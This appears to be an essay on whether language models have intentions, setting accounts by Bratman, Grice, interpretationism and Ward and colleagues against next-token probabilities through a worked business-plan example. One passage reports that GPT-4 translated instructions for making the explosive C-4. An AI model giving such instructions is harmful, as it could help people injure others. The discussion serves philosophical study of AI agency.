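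A model that rejects the business plan can usually answer "Why?", perhaps by pointing out that the sales forecast ignores competitors. But Claude also gave reasons for a word that Lindsey had forced into its reply, so a fluent answer doesn't show that the model wrote the word for that reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach strikingly social, because it starts from questions people ask one another. On this account, "Why did you reject the plan?" is a sensible question to ask an agent. That kind of question doesn't apply to the .8, because the .8 isn't an action.

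### Commitment

For the philosopher Michael Bratman, an intention is a commitment within a larger plan. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday stops weighing up whether to go, unless something like an airline strike reopens the question. They work out how to get to the airport and turn down a dinner at home that evening. Intentions differ from desires in this respect, since the traveller can want both the trip and the dinner but can't sensibly intend both.

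If a model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of .8 as the first word of its reply and "Congratulations" .15, the distribution looks more like two competing desires than a commitment. It would be a better sign of commitment if the model still rejected the plan when someone forced the reply to begin with "Congratulations".

On Bratman's account, we would also expect the model to take further steps, such as choosing which flaws to mention and leaving out advice on how to spend the profits. It should drop the rejection if the user gives a good enough reason, such as that a customer has already paid for the first year's output, whereas a mere habit of rejecting would continue.

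A commitment should withstand some pressure to change, which Hanna and Ameisen don't require of a plan. Some planned words change easily; for example, large Qwen3 models changed planned numbers to fit a wrong verb.

### Meaning something by a word

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes what a speaker means from the kind of meaning in "Those spots mean measles", where the spots are a sign of the disease and nobody means anything by them. As Leighton explains in *Do LLMs Speak?*, Grice requires the speaker to have three intentions: that the audience form a certain belief, that the audience recognise this intention, and that the recognition help to explain why they form the belief. A person who shouts "Fire!" to warn a crowd has all three, but someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic has none, even if the crowd runs for the exits.

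To mean by its reply that the business plan is weak, the model would have to intend the user to come to believe this, partly by recognizing that intention. That would require some representation of the user's beliefs and of how the user will take the reply. The probability of "Unfortunately" doesn't show whether the model has one. Experimenters could tell the model that only a spam filter will read its reply. A speaker with Grice's intentions would then have no reason to choose words for their effect on a reader's beliefs.

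Leighton thinks Grice's conditions are too demanding as a general test of who can use language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well without such layered intentions, and an official's "I now pronounce you" works largely because of the official's role. Leighton also warns against inferring "models lack intentions" from "models lack communicative intentions". An office worker who sends a standard rejection letter intends to turn the applicant down, even if the worker never thinks about how the applicant will interpret it. Similarly, a model could fail Grice's test and still intend to reject the plan.

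### Attitudes as good explanations

The least demanding account is interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances its predictions cover, and how easily we can derive them.

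A person's desire for coffee is a good explanation of why they drink it because it lets us predict that they will stop after a few cups and probably want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the motion of their atoms. By contrast, an apple's "desire" to fall is a poor explanation of its fall because we have no independent way of telling when the apple wants to fall.

If we say the model "wants to write 'Unfortunately'" because the token has a probability of .8, we have only redescribed the number. The claim that the model intends to reject the user's plan lets us predict more, for instance that it will list weaknesses, give a negative verdict when asked for a one-line summary, and add a warning when asked for help writing to investors. If such predictions usually came true, an interpretationist would say that the model has the intention. On this view, the model wouldn't need any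 particular internal state, so failing to find one with probes would matter little.

Lederman and Mahowald compare explaining a model's behavior by its intentions with explaining it by next-word prediction, which may be accurate but is too difficult to use in practice. A simpler alternative is to describe the model's tendencies. "The model tends to reject plans like this one" is as easy to use as "the model intends to reject this plan", and it makes many of the same predictions. The intention adds something only where the two explanations make different predictions, as they might when someone forces the reply to start with "Congratulations".

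### What if the outcome were already secure?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the idea of acting for the sake of an outcome into a calculation. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of an action if the agent would not have acted that way had the action made no difference to the outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, express a similar idea as a guarantee. An agent who does $a$ intends the outcome $o_a$ if some other action $a'$ would be at least as good once it was certain to bring about $o_a$ too:

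$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \le \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ O = o_a]$$

Here $U$ is the value the agent places on what happens. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he knows the fire will.

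Suppose a model can either reject the business plan or praise it. It values the user keeping their savings at 10 and the user leaving pleased at 3. Rejection makes the user doubt the plan and keep the savings. Praise pleases the user, who then invests and loses everything. The table shows the value of each action when different outcomes are guaranteed in advance.

| Secure in advance | Reject | Praise | Does the model intend it? |
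|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | |
| The user keeps the savings | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| The user doubts the plan | 10 | 13 | Yes, as a means |
| The user's business partner is annoyed | 10 | 3 | No |
| The reply begins with "Unfortunately" | 10 | 3 | No |

The model rejects the plan because 10 is more than 3. If the savings were safe anyway, perhaps because a bank had already refused a loan that the plan depends on, praising the plan would be the better choice. If the reply were instead certain to begin with "Unfortunately", the model would still reject the plan, since a favourable reply could also begin that way, as in "Unfortunately for your competitors". By this test, a model can intend to reject the plan without intending the first word of the rejection.

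The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons to act, each sufficient alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Under the full definition, the agent intends the outcomes in the smallest set that, if all of them were guaranteed, would remove the reason to act.

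Ward and colleagues keep this feature but correct another fault. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can count as intending to bring about something it can't influence. For example, a video recommender might count as intending to make a user fall asleep with the app running because it scores best when that happens, even though nothing it recommends makes the user fall asleep. In the corrected version, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

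Random sampling is hard to fit into this framework. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action only if no alternative has a higher expected value. With the values in the table, any praise that followed a random draw of "Congratulations" would be unintended. Ward and colleagues allow for randomness by treating a policy as a fixed rule that takes private random numbers as an input. They ask what the agent meant to achieve by choosing the whole rule, and they say this also captures commitment, because the choice covers all later decisions. But a language model's rule is produced by training, not chosen by the model, so the framework assumes the commitment that we would need to look for under Bratman's account.

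Nobody knows what values to enter in the table for a real model, or whether such values exist. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the system always does what is best for it, even in changed circumstances, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Their example is a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the program still went to the end, so it had not been going there for the coin.

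Ward and colleagues also applied the test to GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical attention.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

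The ambulance case has the same weakness. Researchers can't secure an outcome by editing a prompt, only add a sentence that reports it, and that sentence also changes which continuation is likely. A program that only predicted what a sensible doctor would write would also recommend aspirin. So the test might be detecting the aims of the doctors whose writing the model learned from, as Andreas's view of language models would suggest. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition applies only as far as a model behaves like an agent with a picture of its environment, and that it remains unclear how far models do.

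### Meaningless words?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues from two premises that a model's replies mean nothing. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and the second is that language models can't have those intentions. Readers still treat the replies as meaningful and often learn from them.

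To support the premise about meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker who says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she sees the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They expect most people to call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though a more charitable interpretation was available. They add that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, so something about the speaker must settle which language's conventions apply.

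Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects this premise. Words belong to a language that existed before the model did, and Grindrod argues that a model can use them meaningfully without having mental states of its own. If so, the argument about meaning fails, but this does not show that models have intentions. The other premise is the important one for that question.

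Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, which need not be conscious or carefully formulated. They define it as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. For example, a speaker intends to talk about an animal if her thought about that animal explains what she says. They give several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions.

They point out that a model converts "bat" into the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but Grindrod explains that later layers can use the context to distinguish the two meanings.

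They also argue that training teaches models only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention would be an intention to predict the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict tokens. A system that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics.

Their most relevant argument here is about sampling. Someone giving directions to New York University can choose among many phrasings, but all of them express the same directions. The tokens a model samples from needn't share a meaning, and different draws can lead to contradictory answers, as with "Unfortunately" and "Congratulations". But this contrast doesn't hold for every question. When the invented model answered that a tomato is a fruit, "Yes", "A" and "Botanically" nearly always led to the same answer.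 In such cases, sampling changes the wording but not the message, as when a person chooses how to phrase directions.

The definition of an implicit intention also makes the question partly experimental. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of Claude's hidden states with "Rugby", Claude usually named rugby, so an internal representation helped explain what the model wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the representation stands for a word and not a sport. That objection is about whether a model can refer to things outside its text, and would apply even to a model with a firm plan for its whole reply.

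### A new name

Lederman and Mahowald assume that text from models means something, and ask whether it could do so without intentions. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because it copies words that an author wrote about him. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program that replaces every name in a sentence with a random one from its data could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program copied the name and preserved the structure of the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models similarly take their words from people and keep the text understandable.

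Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics that happen to accompany this feature. If people wrote the same strings but meant different things by them, training would produce the same model.

An invented name poses a different problem, since no earlier text used it for the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But on a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to, so GPT-4 would need to have had that intention.

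The intention might belong to somebody other than the model. Lederman and Mahowald consider these candidates:

- People who rated replies during training could supply it, but models without such training can probably do the task too.
- The developers could supply it, yet two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and its text would seem equally meaningful in both cases.
- The user could supply it, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had generated the prompt.
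- Readers could supply it. This is the option they find most promising, though a simple version would also give meaning to words that the wind happened to trace in sand.

They conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They accept that one could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

The example is weaker than it looks because the model had to keep a secret, so GPT-4 never wrote down whom it had picked. Models that say they have chosen something often haven't. Parts of the description also fit Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. Researchers could test this by generating the reply again several times from the point just after the name. If "Marion Starlight" was Robespierre in some versions and Marie Antoinette in others, GPT-4 can't have been committed to Robespierre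 when it introduced the name.

Another of their examples avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then describes them. The picture is already in the text when the model names its parts, so the names have something definite to refer to.

### Plans of action, and whose they are

Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, which most theories of belief and desire require. They find strong evidence of representations. One of their main examples is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board. Probes on its hidden states identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal states changes its output.

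They are less sure about action. Coding agents, which run a language model repeatedly and give it tools, can break a task into steps, write a plan, test the results and try something else when a step fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of intentions, although the goals come from the user's instructions and the behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from different stages of training.

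Where the goals come from seems a minor problem, since an employee who rejects a business plan on a manager's orders still intends to reject it. A written plan also comes close to what Bratman describes, because later steps can refer back to it and it rules out some alternatives. But the commitment is then partly in the text, and the distribution over the plan's first word contains no record of it.

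Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One reply is that the behaviour serves a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. Another is that every conversation creates a separate agent, so one playing chess today needn't share goals with one that wrote poetry yesterday.

Separate agents in separate conversations could explain why a model rejects a plan in one and praises it in the other, but not if the conversations are identical until the program draws "Unfortunately" in one and "Congratulations" in the other. As with the object in twenty questions, neither conversation can contain a binding choice before the draw. If the agent in the first conversation firmly intends to reject the plan, it must have formed that intention after the first word.

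On a related view, the intention belongs to the character the model plays. The same network can continue the words of speakers with opposite aims, so the aims belong to the speakers, just as the plan to avenge a murdered king belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. Shanahan and colleagues' account of a base model as a superposition of characters encourages this view.

Hamlet is fictional, however, so his intentions can't cause an actor to speak. For a character's intention to explain why a model's words appear, something in the network has to cause them. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, an internal representation of the author influenced the statements that the network produced. If someone who holds the character view says that the character's intention consists of a representation like this, then the network itself contains a state that represents an aim and steers the text towards it, which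 is much of what a model would need to intend its words.

The comparison with theatre also fails when a model can affect things outside the conversation. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't really kill the actor playing Polonius, but a model that plays a strict assessor and has access to email may actually send the rejection. It is also harder to argue that the network is no more connected to a character's aims than to the opposite aims if post-training makes that character appear in nearly every conversation.

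### Is a distribution the wrong kind of thing?

One objection applies whatever goes on inside a model. An intention concerns an outcome, such as turning down a plan, and excludes incompatible outcomes. A next-token distribution assigns probabilities to single tokens, and it can give "Unfortunately" a probability of .8 while still giving "Congratulations" .15. The distribution therefore can't be an intention.

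We could answer part of this by considering outcomes instead of tokens. The chain rule gives the probability of each whole reply, and we could group the replies by verdict. Suppose replies that reject the plan have a total probability of 78%, and those that accept it have 22%. These figures concern the right sort of outcome, but they don't rule out the rival reading.

People can fail to do what they intend, but that doesn't make an intention more like a next-token distribution. Someone who resolves to stop smoking intends to stop altogether, even if they have only a 78% chance of succeeding. The 78% is an estimate of how reliably they will carry out the intention.

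A probability close to 1 for one token doesn't show that the model intends to say it. After "New York Stock", the token "Exchange" might have a probability of .999, but the model needn't have decided on it, because the phrase has almost no other likely continuation.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who equates the distribution with an intention. The best reply is that the distribution may still be evidence of one, just as spots are evidence a doctor can use to diagnose measles. Grice's sense of "mean" is too strict for this purpose, since spots can't have meant measles if the patient never had the disease. A weaker relation is enough. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on some philosophical accounts, a state carries information about something if it makes that thing more probable.

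How much the .8 tells us depends on how often we would see such a number without an intention. If $I$ is the hypothesis that the model intends to reject the plan and $E$ is a high probability for "Unfortunately", then by Bayes' rule

$$P(I \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(E \mid I)\,P(I) + P(E \mid \neg I)\,P(\neg I)}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance the model has the intention. A model with the intention would show the high probability 90% of the time. A model without it would still do so 60% of the time, because requests for verdicts often lead to rejections. Seeing the high probability then raises the chance of an intention only from 50% to 60%.

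Suppose the model also returns to a rejection after someone forces it to begin with "Congratulations". If this happens in 80% of cases with the intention and 20% of cases without it, and the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, the chance that the model has the intention rises from .6 to about .86. The return to a rejection is therefore stronger evidence of the intention than the original probability was.

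This reply won't persuade someone who thinks that no language model could have an intention, because they start from a probability of zero, and no evidence from the distribution can raise it. A model can also have the intention without the distribution showing it. A model that intended to turn the plan down tactfully might open with "Thanks for sharing this" 95% of the time, leaving "Unfortunately" with a very low probability.
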